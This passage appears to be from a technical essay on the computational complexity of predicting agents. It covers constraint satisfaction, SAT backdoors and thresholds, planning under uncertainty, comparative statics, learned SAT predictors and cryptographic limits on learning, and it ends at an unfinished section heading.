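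Schaefer's theorem has six easy cases. In the first, setting every variable to true always works, and in the second, setting every variable to false does. The third covers clauses of at most two variables, and the fourth covers equations about whether a sum is odd or even. The fifth covers Horn clauses, in which at most one variable appears without "not". For example, "not x, or not y, or z" means "if x and y are true, then z is true". The sixth is the fifth with true and false exchanged.

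Horn formulas are easy to solve because we can start with every variable false and make a variable true only when a clause forces us to. If this ends with a violated clause, the formula has no solution. Otherwise we have a solution, and every variable we made true is true in all other solutions. So even if a formula has many solutions, we can predict that these variables will be true in whichever one a working solver returns.

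In all but the first two cases, we can combine solutions into new ones. With clauses of two variables, we can take any three solutions and give each variable the value it has in at least two of them. The result is always a solution. If it violated a clause, each of the clause's two parts would be false in at least two of the three solutions. Both parts would then be false in at least one of the three, so that one would not be a solution. For the equations, we can add three solutions variable by variable and keep only whether each sum is odd or even, which also gives a solution.

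Constraints can also involve more than two values. Colouring a map so that neighbouring countries differ is easy with two colours, because the colour of one country forces its neighbours' colours, and so on. With three colours it is NP-complete. Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk (*A Proof of the CSP Dichotomy Conjecture*) independently proved in 2017 that the same division into easy and NP-complete problems holds for any finite number of values. Bulatov notes that the NP-complete half had long been known, so the main achievement was a polynomial-time algorithm for the remaining cases. Gaysin's *Proof complexity of universal algebra in a CSP dichotomy proof* (2024) formalized the argument that Zhuk's algorithm is correct whenever it reports that there is no solution.

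Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that if P and NP differ, some problems in NP are neither solvable in polynomial time nor NP-complete, but constraint languages of this kind never produce such a problem.

The boundary applies to agents that want to satisfy every constraint. When each clause has two variables, finding an assignment that satisfies all the clauses is easy if one exists, but satisfying as many as possible when the clauses contradict each other is NP-hard.

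### Treewidth and backdoors

Types of constraint that are hard to satisfy in general can be easy when they connect the variables in a simple pattern. Suppose 1,000 true-or-false variables are arranged in a row, and each constraint involves only two neighbours. We can work from left to right and record, for each value of the current variable, whether the earlier variables can take values that satisfy the constraints so far. Each step checks the four combinations of values for two neighbours, so the whole row takes about 4,000 checks, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments in an exhaustive search.

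Treewidth measures how far a pattern is from this simple case. We cover the variables with overlapping groups arranged in a tree, so that every constraint fits inside some group and the groups containing any one variable are connected in the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes that group as small as possible. The row has groups of two, so its treewidth is 1. With a treewidth of 10, a group has up to 2¹¹, or 2,048, combinations of values, so 1,000 groups need up to about two million records. With a treewidth of 50, a single group could need over 2 × 10¹⁵ records.

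The same approach finds shortest tours on road networks of low treewidth. The shortest route for a van serving hundreds of addresses along a valley with a few side roads is therefore easy to predict, even though the number of possible tours is enormous.

A formula may also become easy once a few variables have values. *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity* (Williams, Gomes and Selman, 2003) introduced the term backdoor for such a set of variables. The definition starts from a sub-solver, a polynomial-time program that solves some formulas and rejects the rest as too difficult. A set of variables is a backdoor if giving them the right values lets the sub-solver find a solution. It is a strong backdoor if the sub-solver can settle the resulting formula whatever values they are given.

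The variable x alone is a strong backdoor for the formula (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z), because setting x to either value forces the values of y and z.

Williams and colleagues measured backdoors in practical formulas by recording the smallest number of variables that a solver had to set before its simplification step found a solution:

| Formula | Variables | Backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- |
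| logistics.d (planning deliveries) | 6,783 | 12 |
| 3bitadd_32 | 8,704 | 53 |
| pipe_01 | 7,736 | 23 |
| qg_30_1 | 1,235 | 14 |
| qg_35_1 | 1,597 | 15 |

For the logistics formula, someone who knew the right 12 variables would need to try at most 4,096 combinations of values. But there are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to choose 12 variables out of 6,783, and Williams and colleagues note that finding a small backdoor is hard in general. They showed that a solver can still gain a lot by searching for one, especially with a good heuristic for choosing variables. If the backdoor's size grows only logarithmically with the number of variables, such a solver can finish in polynomial time.

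The survey *Backdoors to Satisfaction* (2011) treats the size of a formula's backdoor as its distance from an easy class, such as one of Schaefer's. If that size is fixed, we can try every set of that many variables, with every combination of values, in polynomial time. But *Existence versus Exploitation* (2017) describes families of formulas that remain NP-complete even though their backdoors grow as slowly as any chosen root of the formula's length. For example, a backdoor of 100 variables in a formula with 10,000 variables still has about 10³⁰ combinations of values.

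Williams and colleagues also discuss the backbone, the set of variables that have the same value in every solution. A predictor who knows the backbone can predict that part of the solver's output with certainty, without knowing which solution the solver will pick. However, finding the backbone is also intractable in general.

### Agents that act over time

How hard it is to predict an agent that makes a series of decisions depends on what the agent can observe. In a Markov decision process, the agent always knows the current state. Suppose a machine is either good or worn. Running a good machine earns €10, and half the time it is worn the next day. Running a worn machine earns €4 and leaves it worn. Repairing it earns nothing that day but makes it good.

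We can predict the owner's choices by working backwards:

1. On the last day, the owner runs the machine whatever its state, and earns €10 if it is good or €4 if it is worn.
2. On the day before, running a worn machine would earn €4 + €4 = €8 over the two days, and repairing it would earn €0 + €10 = €10. The owner repairs it.

Dynamic programming works here too. Each day has two states, so planning 1,000 days takes only 500 times as much work as planning two. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that the general problem is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in P, so using many processors probably wouldn't speed it up much. Using many processors would speed it up if each action had only one possible result.

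*Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* states that these results assume an explicit list of states. A machine with 50 components that each either work or don't has 2⁵⁰ states, about 10¹⁵. When the description lists components instead of states, even deciding whether some plan is likely enough to succeed can be EXPTIME-complete.

Now suppose the owner can't see the machine's condition and only sees whether each day's products are faulty. The owner's choice may depend on the whole history, and there are over a billion possible histories after 30 days. A belief state, which gives the probability of each possible condition of the machine, summarizes everything useful in a history. But different histories can lead to different belief states, so there can still be exponentially many belief states.

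Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning in such a partially observed process is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is limited. If the agent observes nothing, the problem is NP-complete, because a plan is then a fixed sequence of actions. Omid Madani and colleagues showed in 1999 that, with no limit on the number of steps, no program can decide in general whether a good enough plan exists.

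Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that an agent in a partially observed process most likely can't follow the best plan efficiently, even with unlimited time to prepare. A real agent with a hard problem of this kind will therefore often act differently from the ideal one.

The problem is harder still for teams of agents that share a goal but receive different information. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, by Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, shows that deciding whether a team can reach a given expected reward is NEXP-complete, even with two agents and fewer steps than states. In NEXP, every "yes" answer has a proof that we can check in exponential time, but the proof may be exponentially long.

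The proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which every square of a board needs a tile and only certain tiles may be neighbours. A 100-bit number can describe a board with about 2¹⁰⁰ squares on each side. The environment picks two squares at random, tells each agent about one, and asks each for a tile. The agents lose reward if they name different tiles for the same square or incompatible tiles for neighbouring squares. Neither knows which square the other received, so they can be sure of avoiding a loss only if both follow the same valid tiling of the entire board. A program that could tell whether the agents can always avoid a loss could therefore tell whether a valid tiling exists.

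Since P and NEXP are known to be different, no polynomial-time method can solve every such problem. This holds even if the two agents' observations together always reveal the state. If both agents could see all the observations, they would face the same problem as a single agent, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out.

*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies team problems with complexities ranging from NEXP down to P. Some become easier when agents' actions don't affect each other's situations or when the team only has to reach a particular goal. Allowing agents to communicate doesn't change the worst-case complexity of any class the paper considers. This is compatible with the result about shared observations, because sending messages may carry a penalty and the team must decide when to send them.

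### Predictions that need no optimum

A predictor can sometimes rule out outcomes without knowing the best one. For example, an optimizer never chooses a dominated option, meaning one that is worse than some other option in every circumstance.

With straight-line distances, the shortest delivery tour also never crosses itself. If the van drives from A to B and later from C to D, and these two links cross, we can replace them with links from A to C and from B to D, and drive the part of the tour between B and C in reverse. The new links are together shorter than the old ones, because each goes straight between two points that the old links connected by way of the crossing. So we can rule out every tour with a crossing without finding the shortest one.

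In some situations, one option dominates all the others. In a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, someone who values the item at €100 should bid €100. A bid of €120 would do worse if the highest rival bid were €110, because the bidder would pay €10 too much. A bid of €80 would do worse if the highest rival bid were €90, because the bidder would miss a gain of €10. No other bid does better than €100, whatever the rivals do, so predicting the bid requires no information about them. In laboratory auctions of this type, however, people often bid more than the item is worth to them.

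A predictor can also work out which way a choice will move when circumstances change. Suppose a delivery firm earns a fee for each parcel, pays €1 per kilometre, and can drive at most 12 kilometres. Address A is 2 kilometres west of the depot. Addresses B and C are each 5 kilometres east of it and 1 kilometre apart. The firm can serve A with a 4-kilometre round trip, or B and C with an 11-kilometre one, but it can't serve all three.

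At a fee of €5, serving A earns €1 and serving B and C loses €1, so the firm serves A. At a fee of €8, serving A earns €4 and serving B and C earns €5, so the firm serves B and C.

We could have predicted without a map that raising the fee would not reduce the number of parcels. If the fee rises by €3, a plan with two parcels gains €6 and a plan with one gains €3, so if two parcels were at least as good as one before, they are better now. The same argument applies to any number of addresses, even when finding the best set is NP-hard, because the fee doesn't change any plan's driving costs. But this reasoning doesn't predict which addresses the firm will serve, and here the firm stopped serving A when the fee went up.

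Donald Topkis proved a general version of this in 1978. A goal has increasing differences if raising a circumstance, such as the fee, never reduces the gain from moving to a higher choice. Raising that circumstance then never lowers the best choice, and if several choices tie for best, neither the lowest nor the highest of them falls. Sarver (2023), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, uses this to show that a monopolist doesn't reduce output when its cost of producing each extra unit falls, whatever the demand for its product. The older calculus approach needed an assumption about the shape of demand that Sarver considers unrealistic.

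*Monotone Comparative Statics* (Milgrom and Shannon, 1994) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for an agent's best choices to move in one direction as a circumstance rises. For a single choice, the central part is the single-crossing property. If the agent prefers a higher option to a lower one in some circumstance, it must still prefer it when the circumstance rises. This depends only on how the agent ranks its options, so a predictor doesn't need to know how strongly the agent prefers one to another.

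When an agent makes several choices at once, a change that favors more of each can still lower one of them. Sarver gives an example with two choices, x and y, where raising a circumstance t increases the benefit of raising either choice, but raising one reduces the benefit of raising the other. The best choices are x = (5t − 2)/6 and y = (4 − t)/6. As t rises from 1 to 2, x rises from 0.5 to about 1.33, but y falls from 0.5 to about 0.33. The baker with an eleventh oven hour likewise made more biscuits but less bread. Topkis's theorem for several choices therefore also requires that raising one choice never reduces the benefit of raising another.

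Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, showed that a predictor can relax this extra requirement when comparing only two cases, such as a monopolist's output with the output a social planner would choose. Their method constructs a third goal that lies between the other two and meets the requirement, then compares each original goal with it.

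## How hard typical problem instances are

If P and NP differ, every fast SAT solver fails on some formulas, but this doesn't tell us how common those formulas are or whether anyone will ever need to solve one. To estimate how often goal-based prediction will work, a predictor has to know where the instances come from.

### Difficulty depends on who draws the instances

Average-case hardness is how difficult a problem is on instances drawn from a stated distribution, which assigns each instance a probability. The same problem can be easy under one distribution and hard under another. For example, a simple program quickly solves formulas with two variables per clause, but a set containing only formulas that a solver failed to solve is hard.

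Leonid Levin gave the standard definition of "easy on average" in 1986. It averages a small fixed power of the running time, such as its square root, so that a slowdown like squaring every running time doesn't change whether a problem counts as easy. Requiring the average running time itself to be polynomial doesn't have this property. Suppose a program takes n steps on most instances of size n, but 2ⁿ steps on a fraction 1/2ⁿ of them. The average is about n + 1. On a slower kind of computer that squares every running time, the rare instances take 4ⁿ steps and the average is about n² + 2ⁿ, so the same problem would no longer count as easy.

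For some problems, random instances are provably as hard as the worst ones. Gamarnik (2021), in *The Overlap Gap Property*, mentions the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid. Suppose each row is a driver, each column is a van, and an entry is 1 if the driver can drive the van and 0 if not. The permanent then counts the ways to give every driver a different van. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. Richard Lipton showed in 1991 that a fast method for random grids would give a fast method for all grids. For example, the grid with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0) has permanent 1, and we can recover this from random grids, using only remainders after division by 7:

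1. Draw a random grid R, say with rows (3, 5) and (2, 6).
2. Add R to the original grid once, twice and three times. Each result on its own is a completely random grid, so the method for random grids applies. The three permanents are 0, 6 and 5.
3. If we add R t times, the permanent is a quadratic q(t), and every quadratic satisfies q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3). This gives 0 − 18 + 5 = −13, which has remainder 1.

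Nobody knows a similar argument for finding large cliques. In a random network of N people, where each pair knows each other with probability 1/2, the largest clique has about 2 log₂ N members when N is large. A simple method finds one about half that size by going through the people in any order and adding each one who knows everyone chosen so far. Each addition rules out about half of the remaining people, so the candidates run out after about log₂ N additions. Richard Karp pointed this out in 1976 and challenged others to do better, and Gamarnik calls it embarrassing that nobody has.

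Still, half the optimum is far better than fast methods can guarantee in the worst case. If P and NP differ, then for any δ above zero, no fast method can come within a factor of N^(1 − δ) of the largest clique in every network. With a million people and δ = 0.1, that factor is about 250,000.

### Random formulas with three variables per clause

To draw a random 3-SAT formula, we choose three variables at random for each clause and negate each with probability 1/2. The difficulty depends mainly on the number of clauses per variable.

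Each clause rules out 1/8 of all assignments, so a formula with N variables and M clauses has 2ᴺ × (7/8)ᴹ solutions on average. With 100 variables, this is about 2 × 10²⁴ for 100 clauses and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ for 800. The average falls to 1 at about 5.2 clauses per variable, but most formulas already have no solutions at a lower ratio, because a few formulas with very many solutions raise the average. According to Gamarnik, methods from statistical physics predict that this happens above about 4.26 clauses per variable. Mathematicians have proved such predictions for clauses with sufficiently many variables, but not for clauses with three.

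David Mitchell, Bart Selman and Hector Levesque reported in 1992 that solving time peaks near this threshold. With few clauses, a solver can complete almost any early guess into a solution. With many clauses, a wrong guess leads to a contradiction after the solver sets a few more variables, so it soon proves that no solution exists. Near the threshold, a solver often sets many variables before it discovers that an early guess was wrong.

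Formulas well above the threshold are easier than those near it, but they are still hard. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, at any fixed ratio above the threshold, the length of the standard kind of proof that a random formula has no solution almost always grows exponentially with the number of variables.

*On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026) puts the threshold for formulas with n variables at 4.258n + 58.26n^(−2/3) clauses, rounded down. For 200 variables this is 853 clauses, and about half of the random formulas of that size have a solution. For formulas with thousands of variables, the paper lowers 4.258 to 4.158, which removes 500 clauses from a formula with 5,000 variables.

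Away from the threshold, we can predict whether a working solver will find a solution just by counting clauses. At the threshold, the count doesn't help us predict this, and the solver also has to do the most work. Below the threshold, there are usually too many solutions for us to guess which one the solver will return.

### Why many algorithms stop short of the best solution

For random formulas with K variables per clause, where K is large, solutions almost certainly exist up to about 2ᴷ × ln 2 clauses per variable, but all known fast methods for finding them stop working at a lower ratio, about (2ᴷ/K) × ln K. For K = 10, these expressions give about 710 and 236.

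Physicists noticed that near the lower ratio, the solutions split into clusters. Moving from one cluster to another requires changing a large share of the variables and passing through assignments that violate many clauses. But this description doesn't cover a tiny fraction of the solutions, and an algorithm might find one of those. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) therefore describes clustering as a hypothetical explanation of the difficulty, and the overlap gap property as a provable barrier.

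A problem has the overlap gap property if any two near-optimal solutions are either very similar or very different. Gamarnik's main example is splitting a list of items into two groups whose total weights are as close as possible. Suppose there are 1,000 items, with weights drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero, which can be split in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways. Each split has about a 2⁻⁸⁰⁰ chance of a difference below √1000 × 2⁻⁸⁰⁰, so about 2²⁰⁰ splits are this good.

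Almost certainly, no two good splits disagree about exactly 100 items. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ choices for the first split, about 2⁴⁶⁴ ways to choose the 100 items, and a chance of about 2⁻¹⁶⁰⁰ that both splits are good, so the expected number of such pairs is about 2⁻¹³⁶. The same calculation rules out pairs that disagree about any number of items from 1 to about 145, even though there are about 10⁶⁰ good splits.

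This defeats any algorithm whose output changes only slightly when its input does:

1. Take two unrelated lists of weights and turn the first into the second by replacing one weight at a time.
2. Run the algorithm on every list along the way, and count how many items each split places differently from the first split.
3. Good splits of unrelated lists are far apart. If all the algorithm's splits are good, the count therefore starts at 0 and ends beyond the gap.
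4. The gap also applies to good splits of two different lists in the sequence, so the count can't take a value inside it. At some point, replacing a single weight must make the count jump over the gap.

A stable algorithm never makes such a jump, so at least one of its splits isn't good. Many common methods are stable in this sense. *Hardness of Random Optimization Problems for Boolean Circuits* (2020) uses the overlap gap to prove limits on certain logic circuits, on formulas built from low-degree polynomials, and on Langevin dynamics (gradient descent with added random noise).

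For one problem, the best algorithms reach the barrier. The task is to find the largest group of mutual strangers in a sparse random network. Local algorithms, which decide about each person using only the nearby part of the network, reach about half the maximum size. Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan gave the first proof based on the overlap gap, showing that local algorithms can't exceed about 85% of the maximum. Mustazee Rahman and Bálint Virág later lowered this limit to half.

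The argument doesn't cover unstable algorithms such as Gaussian elimination, whose whole answer can change when one equation changes. Gaussian elimination quickly solves random systems of the odd-or-even equations from earlier, even though these systems can also have an overlap gap. So an overlap gap is strong evidence that the usual methods will fail, but it doesn't prove that every fast method will.

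As with the odd-or-even equations, the best possible score is a poor forecast of the score a fast optimizer will reach. In a large random network of N nodes, the largest clique is about twice the size of the one that any known fast method finds. The simple method finds a clique of about log₂ N members, so the size of its result can be predicted closely without running it.

### Formulas from industry

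The formulas that engineers use to check hardware and software can be very large. *GraphBench* (2025) describes a collection of 31,024 formulas from SAT competitions, with a median of about 13,000 variables and a maximum of 25,870,369. *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints* (2025) notes that solvers can often handle practical problems with millions of variables, while random formulas near the threshold are challenging at much smaller sizes. One of its hard test formulas has only 1,000 variables.

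The annual SAT Competition measures how many formulas a solver can finish within a time limit. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the main track, for programs that run on a single processor core, solved 327 of the 400 formulas. For 62 of the 400, the organizers didn't know in advance whether a solution existed. SAtRes, a research group that took part, gives the following year's results in *Our FLoC 2026* (2026).

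| Track | Time limit per formula | Solved by 2025 winner | Solved by 2026 winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main | 5,000 seconds | 327 | 276 |
| Parallel (32 cores in 2026) | 1,000 seconds | 337 | 300 |
| Cloud (800 cores) | 200 seconds | not held | 301 |

The competition uses different formulas each year, so the drop from 2025 to 2026 doesn't show that solvers got worse. The 2026 competition planned to use between 300 and 600 formulas, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*. The cloud winner could use five times as much processor time per formula as the parallel winner but solved only one more formula, so extra hardware seems to help little with the formulas that remain unsolved.

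The competition's formulas aren't a random sample of industrial ones either. SAT Competition asked each 2026 team for 20 new formulas, including at least ten that MiniSat, an older solver, couldn't solve within a minute but the team's own solver could solve within an hour. The 2025 winner's 82% therefore probably understates how often a solver finishes on everyday formulas.

Solvers do well on practical formulas partly because these have structure, such as the small backdoors described earlier or symmetry. If a formula describes a schedule for ten identical vans, swapping the vans in one solution can give up to 10! (3,628,800) equivalent versions. *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) describes a solver that uses a tool called Satsuma to add clauses excluding many of these versions. It then simplifies the formula with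 the solver Kissat and searches what is left. This solver won the competition's parallel and cloud tracks.

Symmetry breaking makes the formula easier to solve, but the clauses that the tool adds determine which solutions remain. Parallel solvers can return different solutions to the same formula on different runs, because the result depends on which processor finishes first. So even with a copy of the agent's program, a predictor might solve an industrial formula in seconds and still find a different solution from the agent's.

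The same solvers can fail on small formulas that lack helpful structure. *Hard Instances on Demand* (2026) compares five solvers on small formulas with a cutoff of 60 seconds. All five failed to finish one formula with 160 variables and 7,308 clauses. Two other formulas had 200 variables and 1,000 clauses each, but Kissat needed 0.19 seconds for one and 9.2 seconds for the other. On a formula with 150 variables, Kissat took 10.4 seconds and another solver took 0.008. So neither a formula's size nor one solver's running time is a reliable guide to how hard the answer is to predict.

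### Training a predictor on solved cases

A predictor could train on formulas with known answers instead of solving each new one. Neural networks need millions of examples, and labelling them all with an exact solver can take too long. Many researchers therefore generate formulas together with their labels, for instance by changing a solved formula in ways that can't affect the answer.

Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, proved that such generators have an unavoidable blind spot. Suppose a generator runs in polynomial time, may use random bits, and always gives the correct label:

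1. When the generator outputs a formula labelled "no solution", write down the random bits it used. There can't be more of them than the generator had steps.
2. Anyone can rerun the generator with the same bits and confirm that it produces this formula and this label. Since its labels are always correct, the bits are a short proof that the formula has no solution.
3. If the generator could produce every formula without a solution, all of them would have short proofs of this kind.

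As with shortest tours, most researchers doubt that such proofs always exist. Their assumption is NP ≠ coNP, where coNP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "no" answers have short proofs. If it is true, every efficient generator of correctly labelled formulas leaves out some formulas.

Labelling the formulas that the generator does produce is an easier problem. Both the "yes" and the "no" answers have short proofs, so the problem can't be NP-hard unless NP equals coNP. It may still be difficult. For example, deciding whether a number has a factor below some limit is a problem with short proofs for both answers, and nobody knows a fast way to solve it.

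At the other extreme, the task can be trivial. Yehuda and colleagues constructed an NP-hard problem for which every efficient generator produces examples whose first bit is, with high probability, the label. A network trained on these examples could score almost perfectly by reading that bit, without learning anything else about the problem.

They also tested a more realistic problem, deciding whether the results of one database query always include those of another. This problem is NP-complete. They labelled a starting set of query pairs with a theorem prover and made 99 variations of each pair by rewriting it in ways that preserve the label. Five networks, each trained on 15 million examples, averaged 94.2% accuracy on new examples made the same way. Accuracy was much lower on all 537,477,120 pairs of queries with two conditions each, where always answering "no" would have scored above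 90%. It was lower still on a balanced set of larger queries.

The experiment shows that a test set made by the same generator can greatly overstate what a network has learned. The theorem may not explain the failure, since networks often do badly on data that differ from their training examples. Yehuda and colleagues say that their result concerns limits on the available data, not on what a network could learn from better data. The result also doesn't apply to training without labels, such as when a network proposes solutions and receives a reward if a check succeeds.

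A predictor for practical formulas may not need the missing ones. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (2026) describes a generator that guarantees correct labels without a solver and imitates the structure of a chosen benchmark. The paper reports that the generator produced data orders of magnitude faster and improved the accuracy of trained networks. If the generator runs in polynomial time, the theorem applies to it, but the formulas it can't produce may be rare in the benchmark.

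The theorem affects a predictor of a particular agent differently. Suppose we record a SAT solver's answers for a year and train a network on them. The solver's answers are the labels, so if it sometimes runs for exponential time, our records don't come from an efficient generator. But the records contain no answer for formulas on which the solver ran out of time, like the 73 that the 2025 winner left unsolved. A network trained on the records may predict this solver well on similar formulas, but we can't conclude that it would predict a better solver, or the same one with a longer time limit.

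The type of network also matters. Many learned SAT solvers use graph neural networks, which represent a formula as a graph of variables and clauses and treat variables in equivalent positions identically. In (x or y) and (not x or not y), the two variables are in equivalent positions, but every solution gives them different values, so such a network can't output a solution. *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* tested 448 formulas from the SAT Competitions of 2020 to 2025 for this kind of obstacle. Only 234 had a solution that such a network could express, whether or not training would find it.

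### Whether human behaviour is learnable from examples

People are agents too, and van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that learning to predict human behaviour from examples is intractable. In the abstract, they call creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition "intrinsically computationally intractable" and conclude that any AI systems created in the short run are "at best decoys".

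In the AI-by-Learning problem, a learner receives samples of situations paired with human behaviour and must find a program, no longer than a given length, that responds appropriately slightly more often than chance. If 10 of 1,000 possible replies suit a situation, a random reply succeeds 1% of the time, and the program must beat this by a margin that doesn't shrink too quickly as situations get longer. The learner is allowed to fail to find such a program on most attempts.

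The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable under standard assumptions. We can draw unlimited examples from an unknown source, each labeled 0 or 1. We know that either some short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and we must decide which. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would solve this problem. We could run the method on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect short program would have to exist, and if the method kept failing, none would.

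In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that the argument switches between two meanings of "the data". In AI-by-Learning, the data are the situations people meet and how they respond, but in Perfect-vs-Chance they can come from any source that a program can sample in polynomial time. A method that learns human behaviour may fail on those other sources, so it needn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance. If the method has to work for every source, the proof holds, but it then shows that no fast method can learn everything. Researchers have known for decades that some easily computed functions are hard to learn.

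Guerzhoy supports this by replacing human behaviour with another task. The proof uses no fact about people, so it would also show that no program can learn to recognize the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Programs have done this since 2012. The proof would even show that no program can learn to tell dark images from bright ones. He compares the mistake to calling a particular formula intractable because SAT is NP-complete, when the formula might have only two variables per clause and so be easy to solve.

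One possible defence is that van Rooij and colleagues allow only sources that a program can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this excludes very little. For example, it still allows sources that produce ungrammatical strings no person would write. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, summarizes the theorem as showing that learning is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". But practical learning systems do make such assumptions. Image-recognition networks, for instance, are usually built to look for the same local patterns everywhere in a picture, which helps them learn from photographs.

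Guerzhoy's objection is convincing because the step from arbitrary sources to human behaviour needs a proof. He doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. To repair the theorem, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that learning it is hard.

Another approach is to try to show that some part of human behaviour is unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, and the results of some algorithms are very hard to predict from examples. Guerzhoy answers that the data might include the intermediate steps, which could make learning much easier. Learning may be impossible if the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key a person uses to encrypt messages, but he doesn't consider that a natural or interesting test of whether a program can learn to behave like a person.

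## Hashes, ciphers and outputs that no learner can predict

An agent with a secret key can produce, in a fraction of a second, outputs that nobody without the key can predict, even after seeing millions of earlier ones. Nobody has proved that such outputs exist, though online banking relies on the assumption that they do. If they don't, a predictor could forecast almost any source of text that runs in a reasonable time, without having its code.

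### Text that is easier to write than to predict

In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of a text, could become more capable than the people who wrote its training text. He pointed out that the internet probably contains lists in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes. Someone can write the line "8633, 89, 97" by multiplying 89 and 97, but a model that has seen only "8633" has to factor it to predict the rest. This is practically impossible when the primes have 1,000 digits.

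His other example uses a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string and is designed so that nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. Anyone can choose a text and write down its hash, followed by the text itself. To predict the text from the hash, a reader has to break the hash function. If the text came first, the reader could predict the hash by computing it.

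Yudkowsky concluded that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than the writer it predicts. The delivery van's planner and its predictor both have to find the shortest tour, but in Yudkowsky's examples only the predictor has a hard problem. The writer of "8633, 89, 97" started with the two primes and multiplied them, while the predictor has to factor 8633.

### One-way functions and pseudorandom functions

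The writer's advantage depends on one-way functions. To define them, suppose we choose an n-bit string x at random and give a program only f(x). The program succeeds if it finds any input that f maps to f(x), even if that input isn't x. The function f is one-way if it can be computed in polynomial time but every polynomial-time program, including randomized ones, has a chance of success that eventually falls below each fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

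Being one-way is a stronger requirement than NP-hardness, because the function must be hard to invert on typical outputs and not only on the worst ones. If P equals NP, no function is one-way, since anyone can check a proposed input by computing f on it. Multiplying two large random primes is a well-known candidate for a one-way function. The definition describes behavior as n grows, so it doesn't directly apply to a hash function whose output always has 256 bits. For such functions, people rely on nobody having found a feasible way to invert them.

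A pseudorandom function has a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute the function quickly. Someone without the key may choose any inputs and see the outputs, but still can't distinguish the function from one whose outputs come from coin tosses. Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom function from any one-way function.

No fast learner can predict a pseudorandom function. Suppose a fast learner studied a million single-bit outputs of such a function and then predicted new ones with 51% accuracy. We could use this learner to tell the function from coin tosses. On 100,000 new inputs, a learner guessing coin tosses would almost always score between 49.5% and 50.5%, so a score of 51% would show that the outputs came from the function. Since the function is pseudorandom, the learner can't exist. Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, concluded that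 any attempt to learn something about such a function would be fruitless.

If the key has 128 bits, 200 outputs almost certainly rule out every key except the right one. The learner has enough data but fails because finding that key takes too long, as can happen with a formula that has exactly one solution.

### Simple functions that cannot be learned from examples

A pseudorandom function may take a complicated program to compute, but Kearns and Valiant showed in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* that some simple functions aren't learnable either, provided that certain ciphers are secure.

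Their argument treats an eavesdropper as a learner. In public-key cryptography, Alice publishes a method for encrypting messages to her and keeps the decryption key secret. Eve, the eavesdropper, can use that method to make as many examples of decryption as she wants, each a ciphertext paired with its message. If Eve could learn decryption from these examples, she could read Alice's mail. A secure cipher therefore gives a function that has a short description, Alice's key, but that nobody can learn from examples.

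In a small example of the RSA cipher, Alice publishes 33 and 3. To send her the number 5, Bob raises it to the third power, which gives 125, and sends the remainder after division by 33, which is 26. Alice uses her secret key, 7, to recover the message: she raises 26 to the seventh power and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 5. She can work out this key because she knows that 33 is 3 × 11. When the primes are hundreds of digits long instead, nobody else knows how to find the key.

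Raising a number to a large power takes a long chain of multiplications, so decryption isn't yet a simple function. Kearns and Valiant shortened the chain by adding some powers of the ciphertext to each example. For 26, the first, second and fourth powers leave remainders of 26, 16 and 25. Eve can compute these herself by repeated squaring, so they reveal nothing about the key. Since 7 = 4 + 2 + 1, Alice only has to multiply the three remainders, and 26 × 16 × 25 again leaves a remainder of 5. Given these powers, a Boolean formula of moderate size can compute each bit of the message.

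A fast method for learning all Boolean formulas of that size would therefore break RSA, even if its predictions were only slightly better than guessing. Kearns and Valiant proved the same for two other kinds of function:

- deterministic finite automata, which read a string once from left to right and remember only which of a limited number of states they are in;
- threshold circuits with a constant number of layers, which they describe as a form of simplified neural network.

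The results hold whatever form the learner's predictions take, so using a more flexible model doesn't help. But they show only that each class contains some functions that are hard to learn. Many small formulas are easy to learn.

Dana Angluin found a fast method for learning finite automata when the learner can choose inputs and see the outputs. Someone who can test an agent in situations they choose may therefore be able to predict it when someone with only a record of its past behaviour can't. But choosing the inputs doesn't help a learner predict a pseudorandom function.

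### Predicting a source if one-way functions don't exist

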